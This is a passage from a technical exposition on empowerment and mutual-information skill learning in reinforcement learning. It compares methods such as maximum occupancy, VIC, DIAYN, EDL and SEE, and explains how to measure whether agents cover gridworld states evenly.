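So sampling is the only one of the four meant to produce even visits. Mohamed and Rezende say sampling has "similar properties" to the greedy policy. The long-run rule partly supports this, because both agents favour cells with high empowerment. But on the 3 by 3 grid with a horizon of one, the sampling agent spends 15% of its time in the centre and the greedy agent spends all of its time there, so their coverage is only slightly similar.

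### Comparison with agents built to occupy many states

Some researchers have proposed rewarding variety in behaviour directly. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S'|sₜ,aₜ)]

The first entropy measures the variety of the agent's choices in a state, and the second measures the randomness of the outcome after each choice. α and β weight the two entropies. A dead agent has only one action left and receives no further reward, so the agent avoids death without a separate reward for survival.

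The maximum-occupancy agent was tested in a grid of four connected rooms, each with food in a corner. It lost a unit of energy per step, gained energy from food, and could no longer move once its energy ran out. Over episodes of 50,000 steps, it entered all four rooms and visited every location at least once, except when each meal gave little energy. An agent that maximised food, with some random actions added so that it survived equally long, spent most of its time at one food source. An agent with purely random actions died before it had visited much of the grid.

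*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares a maximum-occupancy agent with an empowerment agent, which the previous experiment did not include. The agents moved on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Heat maps averaged over 100 episodes show that the maximum-occupancy agent travelled widely and switched between the two sources, while the empowerment agent went to one source and explored only a small area around it.

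Part of this difference comes from the horizon. The two sources are eight moves apart, and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, whereas the maximum-occupancy agent considered the whole discounted future. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge this, saying that a horizon of ten would have taken too much computation. They measured the entropy of visits and the rate of switching between sources only for the maximum-occupancy agent and for agents based on active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce uncertainty and reach preferred states. For the empowerment agent, they give only the heat maps and a sample path.

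The choice of empowerment agent also matters. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that the empowerment policy is deterministic by definition, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that empowerment agents tend to collapse to deterministic policies with little variability. Both statements describe agents that seek empowered states, and neither experiment includes a sampling agent.

The maximum occupancy principle does not guarantee uniform visits either. On the 3 by 3 grid with α = 1 and β = 0, every cell offers five actions if bumping into a wall counts as an action. The best policy is then to act uniformly at random, which gives uniform long-run visits. If the agent cannot choose blocked moves, it has three actions in a corner, four in an edge cell and five in the centre. It then visits a corner, an edge cell and the centre in the ratio 3:4:5 when γ is close to 0, and 1:2:4 when γ is close to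 1, where it becomes the path-uniform agent. Whether wall bumps count as actions therefore determines whether a far-sighted agent spends 11% or 25% of its time in the centre. With β above zero, the agent also values random outcomes for their own sake. In a version of the four-room grid where one room moved the agent at random, a larger β drew it more strongly into that room.

The maximum-occupancy agent has its clearest advantage over repeated sampling in worlds where the agent can die. In the four-room grid, being at a given position with no energy left is a distinct end state like any other. A sampling agent close to starvation would give that state the same probability as one where it has just eaten, while the maximum-occupancy agent heads for the food with almost no variation in its actions.

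## Replacing action sequences with skills

A sampling agent commits to a whole sequence of actions and carries it out whatever happens. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC) replaced the sequence with a label. The agent draws a label z at the start of a run and keeps it, and a policy π(a|s,z) chooses each action based on the current state and the label. Gregor and colleagues called the policy for one label an option, but most later authors call it a skill. Because a skill responds to the current state, it can correct a failed move. An agent also needs far fewer skills than sequences, because skills are distinguished only by their outcomes. On the open grid with a horizon of five, 61 skills can reach every cell that the 3,125 sequences reach.

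The objective keeps its form, with the label in place of the action sequence:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

An agent that uses action sequences can choose only how often to use each one, because the world determines where it leads. Skills also let the agent learn how to act for each label, and so change where that label leads. For a given set of skills, I(Z;S) is the effective empowerment described earlier. Its maximum over all sets of skills and label probabilities is the potential empowerment of an agent that can react.

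The second expansion suggests a way to learn. Gregor and colleagues train a second model, q(z|s), to guess the label from the state the agent reached. Later papers call this model a discriminator. The agent's reward is

r = log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z)

With 30 equally likely labels, the agent receives a reward of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits in a state where the discriminator gives the right label probability 1, and zero where it gives every label probability 1/30. The average reward never exceeds I(Z;S), and equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are correct. Training therefore moves each skill towards states that the other skills do not visit.

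### Which states count

In VIC, the discriminator receives only the skill's final state, so the route to it does not matter. In their grid experiment with 30 skills, Gregor and colleagues ended each skill with probability 0.05 per step, which makes the distribution of final states the discounted state occupancy with γ = 0.95.

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known successor. Its discriminator is applied separately to each state the agent visits, so the agent gets a reward at every step, but shared stretches of a route now lower its total reward. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a hallway that opens into a large room. All skills had to pass through the hallway, where the discriminator could not tell them apart. The agent still learned skills that leave it, because later rewards in the room made up for the low rewards in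 the hallway.

DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting randomly. The full objective is

I(Z;S) + H(A|S,Z)

The last term is the entropy of the skill's actions, which the implementation multiplies by 0.1. A skill that acts randomly but must remain recognisable does best far from the other skills, where a random step will not take it into the states they visit.

*Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) surveys further variants. One of them, VALOR, has a discriminator that takes the whole sequence of states as input, which favours skills that move in distinctive ways over skills that reach distinctive destinations. Theoretical work mostly uses discounted occupancy.

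### Fixed or learned label probabilities

Empowerment is defined by maximising mutual information over the label probabilities as well as the skills. Gregor and colleagues describe how to learn both, but *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) notes that they kept the label probabilities fixed in their experiments. When Eysenbach and colleagues used VIC to learn the probabilities on a simulated running robot, it soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more diverse skills gained probability and the others then got no practice. DIAYN therefore keeps all labels equally likely.

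When there are few labels, making them equally likely can lower the maximum mutual information. Ji and colleagues prove this with a world like the earlier one in which only the unreliable action B can reach cell Y. The maximum, 0.322 bits, requires using B 40% of the time. Two equally likely labels give at most 0.311 bits, although they raise the visits to Y from 20% to 25%. With five equally likely labels, the agent can assign two to B and recover the maximum. Ji and colleagues also show that drawing the label uniformly from a continuous range never lowers the maximum, because the agent can give each skill as large a share of the range as it needs.

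### The ceiling of log N

Since H(Z|S) cannot be negative, the mutual information between N skills and the states they visit is at most H(Z) ≤ log₂ N bits. It reaches log₂ N when the skills are equally likely and no two skills share a state. As long as both conditions hold, the number of states each skill visits does not affect the objective.

Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, illustrate this with four skills on a 10 by 10 grid. If each skill goes to a different neighbouring cell, the cell identifies the skill, and the mutual information is already at its maximum of 2 bits. The agent has explored four cells out of a hundred. Other sets of four skills score exactly the same:

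| Cells that each skill visits equally often | H(S) | H(S∣Z) | I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1, 1, 1 and 97 | 3.65 bits | 1.65 bits | 2 bits |
| 25, 25, 25 and 25 | 6.64 bits | 4.64 bits | 2 bits |

In the last row the agent covers the grid uniformly, and in the first its state entropy is 4.64 bits lower. H(S|Z) rises by the same amount as the state entropy, so the mutual information does not change. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* compares the first two kinds of set in a maze and concludes that mutual information is an ambiguous guide to exploration, because it is equal for both although the second covers twice as many cells.

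The objective is still ambiguous when written as H(S) − H(S|Z). Laskin and colleagues point out that an agent given this reward may visit many states at first but can still settle on the four neighbouring cells once its discriminator is accurate. Their method, CIC, therefore rewards the entropy of visits separately.

Reaching the ceiling does guarantee some coverage. State entropy is never less than I(Z;S), so N skills that reach the ceiling effectively visit at least N states. If there are n states in total, state entropy is at most log₂(n/N) bits below its value for uniform visits. On the 10 by 10 grid, this bound is 4.64 bits for 4 skills, 1 bit for 50 and zero for 100, so 100 skills can reach the ceiling only if the agent visits every cell equally often. Laskin and colleagues describe such a one-to-one match between skills and cells as memorising the environment and regard it as a possible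 drawback of large skill spaces, though an engineer who wants coverage would aim for it.

Few published methods have used so many skills relative to the size of their state spaces. The largest discrete skill dimension listed by Laskin and colleagues is 128, for DIAYN. On a 100 by 100 grid, 128 skills can carry at most 7 bits, while uniform coverage requires 13.29. The remaining 6.29 bits would depend on chance or on the extra term for random actions.

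### The shape of what an agent can do

The ceiling matters when labels are scarce. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) analyses the case where the agent may use as many skills as it likes. It represents each policy by its discounted occupancy, a list with one probability per state. The probabilities add up to 1, so in a world with three states each policy is a point in a triangle.

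Not every point is achievable, since the agent may need time to leave one state or may be unable to stay in another. But if two points are achievable, so is every point on the line between them. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each run to choose between the two policies, and a single policy always exists with the same average occupancy. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

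In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts in cell 3 and has three actions in each cell has 3⁵ = 243 deterministic policies, but many differ only in cells the agent never enters. The 243 policies produce just nine different occupancies. In five of these, the agent goes to a cell and stays there. In the other four, it ends up alternating between two neighbouring cells.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that skills which maximise mutual information lie at corners of the polytope. A skill anywhere else is a mixture of corners, and the agent could gain information by using those corners as separate skills instead. The optimality conditions for noisy channels also imply that all the skills in use have the same KL divergence from their average occupancy, and that no other policy has a larger divergence. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the five skills that go to a cell and stay are all 1.75 bits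 from the average. The four back-and-forth policies are only 1.00 or 1.07 bits away, so the agent never uses them.

Equal distance also limits the number of distinct skills. The average occupancy of |S| states has |S| − 1 free numbers, and the common distance adds one more. Each new skill adds one equation that these |S| numbers must satisfy, so |S| skills determine all of them. The agent therefore learns at most |S| distinct skills, unless more corners happen to lie at the same distance. Extra labels only duplicate existing skills. The agent can also learn fewer, and Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state world in which it uses two.

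A polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions, and every corner is the best policy for some reward. The learned skills therefore miss most of the policies that a later task might require. Eysenbach and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt methods that only try out the learned skills and keep the best one.

### What the average occupancy is good for

The same paper shows that the average occupancy of the skills is optimal in another sense. Suppose an agent starts with occupancy ρ, an opponent picks a reward, and the agent changes its occupancy to ρ'. Its total cost is

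(best achievable reward − reward of ρ') + D(ρ'‖ρ)

The first part is regret, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. If the agent picks the best ρ' each time, the starting point with the lowest worst-case total is the average occupancy of the skills, and that total equals the maximum mutual information. This starting point prepares the agent best for an unknown task because its distance to the furthest policy is as small as possible.

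This gives a reason to want the average that mutual information produces, whether or not it is uniform, but the reason depends on how the agent adapts. In the proof, the agent moves directly from one occupancy to another, which requires knowing how changes to its policy affect the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a somewhat unrealistic model of learning.

Ji and colleagues' result that empowerment is a radius, measured in KL divergence, applies to the whole polytope P(s) of occupancies achievable from a start state s, and also holds for continuous states:

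E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q)

If empowerment is finite, the centre q* is unique, and the average occupancy of any optimal set of skills must equal it. With only four labels on the 10 by 10 grid, an engineer could pick the set with the widest coverage from several equally good ones. The objective determines the average when labels are unlimited, so how evenly the skills cover the states on average depends only on how close q* is to uniform.

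### Why the centre is rarely uniform

In some of Ji and colleagues' worlds, for example, each skill reaches its own target in one step and stays there. With four targets and a discount of 0.5, the start state accounts for half of each skill's occupancy and the skill's target for the other half. Averaged over four equally likely skills, the occupancy is 1/2 at the start state and 1/8 at each target.

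Each skill's divergence from this average is

0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.5) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.125) = 1 bit

so the empowerment is 1 bit, even though the agent has four perfectly reliable choices. The entropy of the average is 2 bits, 0.32 bits below the maximum of log₂ 5. No policy could do better here, because every policy spends half its occupancy at the start. The uniform distribution lies outside the polytope.

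With a discount of 0.8, the start state and each of the four targets get exactly 1/5 of the visits, so the distribution is uniform. With 0.99, the start state gets 1% and each target gets 24.75%. The targets' shares are always equal, but whether the start state's share matches them depends on the discount, which the engineer may have chosen for other reasons.

In the corridor, the agent can stay at the start if it wants to, and the uniform distribution is achievable for γ = 0.9. The optimum still favours cells near the start:

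| Discount | Cell 3 (start) | Cells 2 and 4, each | Cells 1 and 5, each | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 3.8% | 0.70 bits |
| 0.9 | 29.7% | 20.7% | 14.4% | 1.75 bits |
| 0.99 | 21.4% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 2.23 bits |
| None, state after two steps | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.32 bits |

A skill that goes to cell 5 spends some of its occupancy passing through cells 3 and 4, where the observer could mistake it for another skill, while the skill that stays in cell 3 passes through no other cells. For the divergences to be equal, a cell's share must shrink by the same factor with each further step from the start. That factor is 2^(h(γ)/γ), where h(γ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ. It is 4 for a discount of 0.5, 1.44 for 0.9 and 1.06 for 0.99.

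Even a factor close to 1 matters over a long distance. If the agent starts at one end of a 100-cell corridor and γ = 0.99, the random stopping time averages 99 steps, exactly the length of the trip to the other end, but the far cell gets only 1/270 as many visits as the start. With γ = 0.999, it gets a little under half as many. An engineer who sets the discount so that the average stopping time matches the size of the map should therefore expect very uneven coverage.

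In the five-cell corridor with a discount of 0.9, an agent that chooses its label probabilities to make its average state visits uniform loses only 0.05 of its 1.75 bits. It evens out its visits by going to cells 1 and 5 in 49% of its runs instead of 36%.

### When uniform visits return

Discounting is harmless if the observer looks only at the state after a fixed number of steps. In a deterministic world, the agent can then assign a skill to each of the n(s) reachable states, and the end states are uniformly distributed by the same argument as for action sequences. This requires at least n(s) skill labels.

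If all steps count, the optimum can still approach uniform coverage as the discount approaches 1, provided the agent can reach every state and stay there, and has enough labels. Travel then takes up a negligible share of the occupancy, so each corner of the polytope puts almost all its weight on one state, and the point equally far from all the corners approaches the uniform distribution. Random outcomes can prevent this, as they can with action sequences, by making some states harder to stay in than others.

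The term in DIAYN's objective that rewards random actions could let a few skills cover many states. Eysenbach and colleagues, who introduced DIAYN, state that on gridworlds the unique optimum divides the states evenly among the skills, and that each skill visits its own share uniformly in the long run. Four skills on the 10 by 10 grid would then cover 25 cells each, and the log N ceiling would no longer be ambiguous.

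The borders between the parts complicate this result. Uniformly random actions gave uniform visits on the 3 by 3 grid because bumping into a wall counted as an action. At a border with another skill's part there is no wall, so the skill has to avoid crossing, which leaves it fewer actions to choose from. Suppose two skills share a corridor of four cells, with the actions left, stay and right and a very small weight on action entropy. One skill keeps to cells 1 and 2. It has three safe actions in cell 1 but only two in cell 2, and its action entropy is highest when it spends 72% of its time in cell 1. The other skill does the same at the far end. With each skill used half the time, the outer cells get 36% of visits each and the inner cells 14% each, so the entropy of the visits is 0.15 bits below that of uniform visits.

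## Learning from samples: why agents keep to states they know

The calculations so far apply to an agent that knows where its actions lead. An agent that has to learn this has only a record of the states it visited and the actions it took. Most learning methods use this record to train a model like the discriminator to guess which skill or action sequence the agent used, rather than to model the dynamics.

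### A decoder in place of the dynamics

Mohamed and Rezende call the guessing model a decoder and write it q(a|s',s). It stands in for the true probability p(a|s',s) that the agent took sequence a, given where it started and ended. Mutual information is the average of log p(a|s',s) − log ω(a|s). Adding and subtracting log q inside that average gives

I(A;S'|s) = E[log q(a|s',s) − log ω(a|s)] + E[D(p(·|s',s)‖q(·|s',s))]

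The last term is an average KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(A;S'|s) ≥ E[log q(a|s',s) − log ω(a|s)]

The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities are correct. The same steps with a skill label in place of the action sequence give I(Z;S) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)], and the quantity inside the average is VIC's reward. The agent can estimate either bound by drawing an action sequence or a label, acting, and observing the result, without needing the probability of that result.

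In the two-cell corridor, a poor decoder lowers the average reward. When the robot starts in the left cell and its three actions are equally likely, the mutual information is 0.918 bits. If it ends in the left cell, "left" and "stay" are equally likely to have been the action. A decoder that instead assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the average reward to 0.427 bits. The 0.491-bit difference is the KL divergence between the true and guessed probabilities, 0.737 bits, multiplied by the 2/3 of runs that end in the left cell.

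Mohamed and Rezende alternately improve the decoder and the source distribution. For a given decoder, their new source distribution is proportional to exp(β E[ln q(a|s',s)]), where the constant β keeps the distribution from spreading without limit in continuous problems. With an exact decoder and β = 1, this is the Blahut-Arimoto update, so end states are again uniform in the deterministic case. Other values of β can make them non-uniform. On the 13-cell grid, at the optimum for β = 0.5, the agent ends at its start 12.7% of the time and at each tip 5.7%, instead of 7.7% for each.

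They tested the method on small grid worlds, where they could also compute empowerment with Blahut-Arimoto. The learned version took only images of 20 by 20 pixels as input. In a map with two rooms, its empowerment values had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact ones and an R² of 0.90. The lower R² presumably reflects an offset or a difference in scale, since a straight line fitted to perfectly correlated values would also have an R² of 1.00. This doesn't matter for an agent that seeks empowerment, because it only needs to know which states have more of it.

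The test compared maps of empowerment, though, not visits. The agent then acted greedily on the map, so the experiment gives no evidence about how evenly the learned source distribution would have spread its end states. In a deterministic world where n(s) is known, the bound itself gives some evidence, because the end states' divergence from uniform is at most log₂ n(s) minus the bound. On the open grid with a horizon of five, a bound of 5.7 bits on fresh samples would guarantee a divergence of at most 0.23 bits.

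### What an unvisited state pays

The bound holds for the states the agent visits under its current policy. It gives no guidance about states outside that set, and this is where Campos and colleagues locate the coverage problem. They analyse an agent with N equally likely skills and perfect estimates of where each skill goes. Its reward, log q(z|s) + log N, equals log N in a state that only the current skill visits. For a state that no skill has visited, the data do not determine q at all. Campos and colleagues assume that the discriminator then considers every skill equally likely, so q = 1/N and the reward is zero. With ten skills, the rewards are:

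| Who visits the state | q(z∣s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current skill | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| The current skill and one other, equally often | 0.5 | 2.32 bits |
| All ten skills, equally often | 0.1 | 0 bits |
| Nobody so far | 0.1 (assumed) | 0 bits |
| Almost only other skills | 0.01 | −3.32 bits |

A skill that stays in a state no other skill visits can collect 166 bits of reward in a 50-step episode. If it spends ten of those steps in new states, it loses 33 bits. Once the discriminator had learned to associate the new states with the skill, they would also give 3.32 bits per step, but this would only return the agent to its earlier reward.

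Some methods use the other expansion, H(S) − H(S|Z), and predict the state from the skill. Their reward is the logarithm of a ratio: q(s|z) divided by its average over all skills. In a state that only one skill visits, the ratio is N, the number of skills. In a new state, q(s|z) approaches zero at the same rate for every skill, so the ratio approaches 1 and the reward again approaches zero. This form of the objective therefore doesn't encourage agents to visit new states either.

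The last row of the table qualifies the result. A skill earns a higher reward in a new state than in one that belongs to another skill, so the reward can push skills into new states when they are crowded together. This effect stops once each skill has some states of its own.

The reward of zero in unfamiliar states also depends on the discriminator guessing uniformly there. Campos and colleagues consider a discriminator with an extra "background" class for unfamiliar states, which would make the reward minus infinity there. In their plots, the trained neural network instead divided the whole maze into regions, including places the agent had never been, so a new state could give as much reward as a familiar one. In the other form of the objective, some skills even had their highest reward in an unexplored place, because the model assumed that each skill's states follow a Gaussian distribution.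 The analysis explains why the agent has no incentive to leave the states it knows, but the reward does not always drop from log N to zero when a trained agent reaches a new state.

### Ten skills in a maze

Campos and colleagues tested both forms in continuous two-dimensional mazes. The agent observed its position but not the walls, started somewhere in a 1 by 1 tile, and moved up to 0.95 units along each axis per step, for 50 steps. For the first form, they used a version of VIC that counts every state along the way, which is DIAYN without its reward for random actions. For the second, they simplified DADS, which predicts how the state changes under each skill. They trained each method to learn ten skills and tuned its settings separately.

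In a 10 by 10 maze with narrow passages, most skills learned by both methods went to different parts of the first room. Plots of 20 runs per skill show that training did not extend the area reached by an untrained policy with random weights. In a simpler 5 by 5 maze, neither method reached the right-hand side. In a corridor 12 units long, moving the start from the centre to the left produced completely different skills. The 50-step horizon did not limit the agent here, because it was long enough to cross the corridor almost four times and so reach the same places from either start.

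Poor coverage like this can come from the objective itself or from problems in optimising it, and the two causes call for different repairs. Campos and colleagues attribute their result to optimisation. An engineer can check which cause applies by building a set of skills that covers the maze and calculating its mutual information. If this set scores higher than the learned one, the learner missed a better solution, but if it doesn't, even a perfect learner could have settled on skills that stay in the first room.

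Their mazes probably have both problems. The skills strengthened what a random policy did at the start of training, which is a failure of optimisation. But the discriminator plots also show that a skill could collect its maximum reward just by entering its region, and ten distinguishable skills cannot give more than log₂ 10 bits of mutual information, however far they travel. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where only the objective fails. An agent starts at the centre of a disc and can see its position. Its skills can divide the disc into sectors, so a short step in the right direction is enough to identify the skill, and better learning would not make the agent walk to the edge.

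### Choosing the states before the skills

Campos and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy called Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), which separates the search for states from the learning of skills.

1. Explore: fix a distribution over states, normally uniform, and collect samples from it.
2. Discover: train a network to compress each sampled state into one of ten codes and reconstruct the state from its code. The codes become the skill labels, and the network supplies q(s|z).
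3. Learn: train a policy with the reward log q(s|z).

Because the state distribution is fixed, its entropy no longer depends on what the agent does, and the reward stays the same throughout training. In the earlier methods, the agent's behaviour determined which states the discriminator learned about, and what it learned determined where the agent went.

For the first stage, Campos and colleagues used either an oracle that samples valid positions or State Marginal Matching, which trains a policy to visit all states equally often. In the 5 by 5 maze, EDL's skills spread over the whole area with either source, although State Marginal Matching collected more samples near the walls and shifted the skills slightly. In the corridor, EDL learned very similar skills with both sources. In a tree-shaped maze, sampling only from the right-hand side confined the skills to that side.

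State Marginal Matching failed to explore the harder maze, which had narrow passages, so the experiment had to use the oracle instead. The reward also created traps, because a Gaussian measures distance in a straight line and ignores walls. A skill could get stuck on the wrong side of a wall from its target, and escaping required an additional method called Sibling Rivalry. With the oracle and Sibling Rivalry, the ten skills spread across the maze. The experiment shows that the agent could learn widely spread skills once it knew which places existed, but not how it could discover those places, since an oracle that samples every valid position uniformly has already solved the coverage problem.

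EDL optimises the same formula as earlier methods, as Campos and colleagues write, but it also fixes the state distribution, which changes which solutions are allowed. On the 10 by 10 grid, for example, four skills that only go to neighbouring cells score as well as four skills that cover the whole grid. EDL rules out the first four because the states they visit are not uniformly distributed over the grid. The even coverage therefore comes from the engineer's choice of distribution, not from maximising mutual information.

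The third stage loses some of this coverage again. The reward log q(s|z) is highest at the centre of the region of the maze assigned to a skill, so the best policy goes to that point and stays near it. The agent therefore mostly visits ten well-spaced points and the paths to them. The published evidence is plots of those paths, which show a clear improvement but don't measure how evenly the agent visits the maze.

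### Comparing against the wrong end states

Another family of estimators trains a network to tell real combinations of state, action and result from false ones. Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) is one example. It trains a scoring function T to maximise

E[T over real combinations] − log E[exp(T) over false combinations]

and the maximum equals the mutual information. InfoNCE, a related method, has the network pick the real result from a list of candidates.

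The choice of false combinations determines which mutual information comes out. The easy way is to shuffle the results within a batch of experience, so that each state and action gets a result from some other moment. Belikov points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that this does not estimate empowerment. Empowerment compares the real result with other results the agent could have reached from the same state, whereas shuffling compares it with results from anywhere. The estimate is then

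I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'|S) = H(S') − H(S'|S,A)

The extra term, I(S;S'), does not involve the action. Shuffling gives 3.17 bits instead of 1.72 for the agent that acts at random on the 3 by 3 grid, and 6.64 bits instead of zero for the robot on a fixed tour of 100 cells.

Belikov objects that this error does not help an agent widen its coverage, though it looks helpful because the agent needs to raise H(S'). H(S') is a property of the whole batch and is the same for every episode in it, so no single action can raise it and the agent cannot tell which of its actions widened its coverage. The agent can still improve only the second term, and it may do that by settling in a few states where results are easy to predict.

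The objection holds for the batch average, but it is too strong for the score of a single transition when the network is perfectly trained. That score would be log p(s'|s,a) − log p(s'), plus a constant, which is higher for rarely visited states and so would reward novelty. Real networks seldom reach this optimum. Belikov gives the example of a strategy game, in which a base with five workers looks much the same a few seconds later and nothing like a distant part of the map. The network can pick out the real result without using the action, so its loss falls almost to zero and learning stops. InfoNCE's estimate also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64.

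The fix is to compare each result with others from the same starting state. *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (Kumar, 2018) does this with a learned model that predicts the results of alternative actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the agent with this extra reward consistently left the first room, while an agent with only the game's own score earned nothing. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) trains separate models of p(s'|s,a) and p(s'|s) and uses their ratio to choose among candidate actions. In tests with 50 random seeds, a stronger preference for empowerment helped the agent find a goal from random starts but hurt it in a balancing task that began in the best state. Leaving a room is a sign of exploration, but both papers measure task scores and neither tests whether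 the agent visits states evenly.

### Larger worlds

Recent work has extended these methods well beyond small mazes, but not all of it learns from samples. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, by Schneider and colleagues, still calculates empowerment exactly on a small grid and uses it to prepare an agent for later tasks. With a horizon of 32 steps, empowerment was almost the same across the grid, so the paper adds up empowerment over many horizons and gives longer ones less weight. This gives the agent a reason to move again, but it still seeks states with high empowerment.

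*Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) learns from predicted outcomes in a compressed description of the state and subtracts a penalty where the predictions do not match. It learned large sets of skills in random environments without a simulator. Large sets matter for coverage because a small set can carry little information. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes that Levy and colleagues (2025) use the state after a fixed number of steps instead of a discounted average over time. In a deterministic world with enough labels, this makes a uniform distribution over end states optimal.

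The largest test so far is SEE, a method that Ji and colleagues present in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. One policy learns skills, and their average reward from a given state is used to estimate that state's empowerment. A second policy steers the agent towards states where the estimate is high. In each episode, the agent follows the second policy and then runs a random skill from the state it has reached. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the second no longer reliably reached the centre of an arena.

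In Crafter, a survival game with 17 actions, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements after a billion steps. The best earlier exploration method without external rewards had reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. In an arena with a simulated four-legged robot, the seeking policy walked to the middle and stayed there, and the skills then spread out across the arena. Mohamed and Rezende's method, which had closely matched the exact values on small grids, barely moved the robot.

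A version of the shuffling problem appears here. If the classifier that identifies skills treats a state from the middle of a run as the starting point, that state already reveals part of the label, and the estimate counts this information along with what the agent does next. Ji and colleagues found that the correct, conditional estimate worked best in Crafter. In the arena, however, it led the agent to make tiny movements that identified the skill but didn't take the agent anywhere, and the theoretically less accurate estimate led to better behaviour.

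Ji and colleagues report that SEE visited diverse states in all their continuous environments. But their main measures there are the distances to the centre, to a ball or to a set of blocks. These improve when the seeking policy stays in one place, so coverage should be measured on the states the skills visit.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate empowerment from existing recordings, without letting the agent act. They use 50 skills and add a little noise to the actions. Without the noise, any two paths that never meet would count as perfectly distinct, however close together they ran, and the estimate could reach γ log₂ 50 = 5.59 bits almost everywhere. They also adapted older estimators for comparison. One, based on DADS, gave its maximum possible value nearly everywhere in a maze, and another,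 which uses the same formula as MINE, produced values with practically no upper limit. Their own estimate was highest at the maze's two junctions and low in dead ends.

They also avoid rewarding the agent for every step it spends in an empowered state, since it might then never leave. Their bonus depends on the highest empowerment anywhere along a run, so moving on does not reduce it. The bonus raised the success rate of an agent given goals to reach on five combinations of task and dataset, and did not lower it on the rest. The goals were spread across each environment, so a higher success rate means that the agent reached more of them, but it could still pass through most of the space very rarely.

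## Adding what mutual information lacks, and measuring coverage

Success rates, distances and plots of paths can show that an agent travels, but not how evenly it visits its states. To measure evenness, an engineer should keep separate records of the state in which each plan ends, the states the agent passes through on the way, and the states it occupies over a long run without resets. Pooling these records hides problems. For example, a sampling agent may end its plans evenly across a grid but cross the centre more often than the corners. If the agent has skills, each record should include the skill's label, which is needed to estimate mutual information.

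### What to report

For each record, the engineer can report the number of distinct states visited, the entropy of the visits divided by log₂ n, and the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, where n is the number of states the agent could have visited. A deterministic simulator can list these states. The count is the weakest measure, since a cell crossed once adds as much as one visited a thousand times. The entropy ratio makes maps of different sizes comparable, and the divergence gives the shortfall from maximum entropy in bits. A ratio of 0.95 is a shortfall of 0.16 bits on 9 cells and 0.66 bits on 10,000.

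The direction of the divergence matters. If an agent visits 99 of 100 cells equally often and never enters the last one, D(visits‖uniform) is only 0.0145 bits, but D(uniform‖visits) is infinite. An engineer who needs every cell visited should therefore also report the lowest visit count.

Short records make coverage look worse than it is. Let p be the true distribution of visits over n states and p̂ the observed frequencies in N independent observations. The entropy of p̂ is lower than that of p by an average amount equal to the expected value of D(p̂‖p). For large N, this bias is about

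(n − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

The bias from finite sampling is 0.04 bits with 61 end states and 1,000 plans. With only 100 observations on the 3 by 3 grid, it is 0.058 bits, more than twice the real shortfall of the one-step sampling agent.

The formula is accurate only with several observations per state. On a 100 by 100 grid with 10,000 observations, it gives a bias of 0.72 bits, but the actual bias for a perfectly uniform agent is 0.83 bits. That agent visits only about 6,300 of the 10,000 cells. One safeguard is to draw N states from a uniform random number generator and calculate the same figures for comparison. Successive states in a run are not independent, so N should count separate plans or widely spaced moments.

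The failures described earlier look different in these figures. The values below have no sampling error:

| Case | Record | States visited | Entropy ÷ log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions on the open grid, horizon 5 | End states | 61 of 61 | 0.85 |
| No "stay" action, horizon 2 | End states | 9 of 13 | 0.86 |
| One of two cells is hard to reach reliably | End states | 2 of 2 | 0.72 |
| 100-setting dial in a five-cell corridor | End cells | 5 of 5 | 0.13 |
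| Repeated one-step sampling on the 3 by 3 grid | Long run | 9 of 9 | 0.99 |
| Seeking agent on the 3 by 3 grid | Long run | 1 of 9 | 0 |
| Four skills that go to neighbouring cells, 10 by 10 grid | All skills pooled | 4 of 100 | 0.30 |

A full count with a low ratio can have several causes. For the dial, recalculating the ratio over combinations of cell and setting gives 1.00, so the unevenness comes from the state description. If the ratio stays low after such a recalculation, the engineer can check whether the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has converged. If it has, the uneven visits are optimal, usually because some outcomes are less predictable than others.

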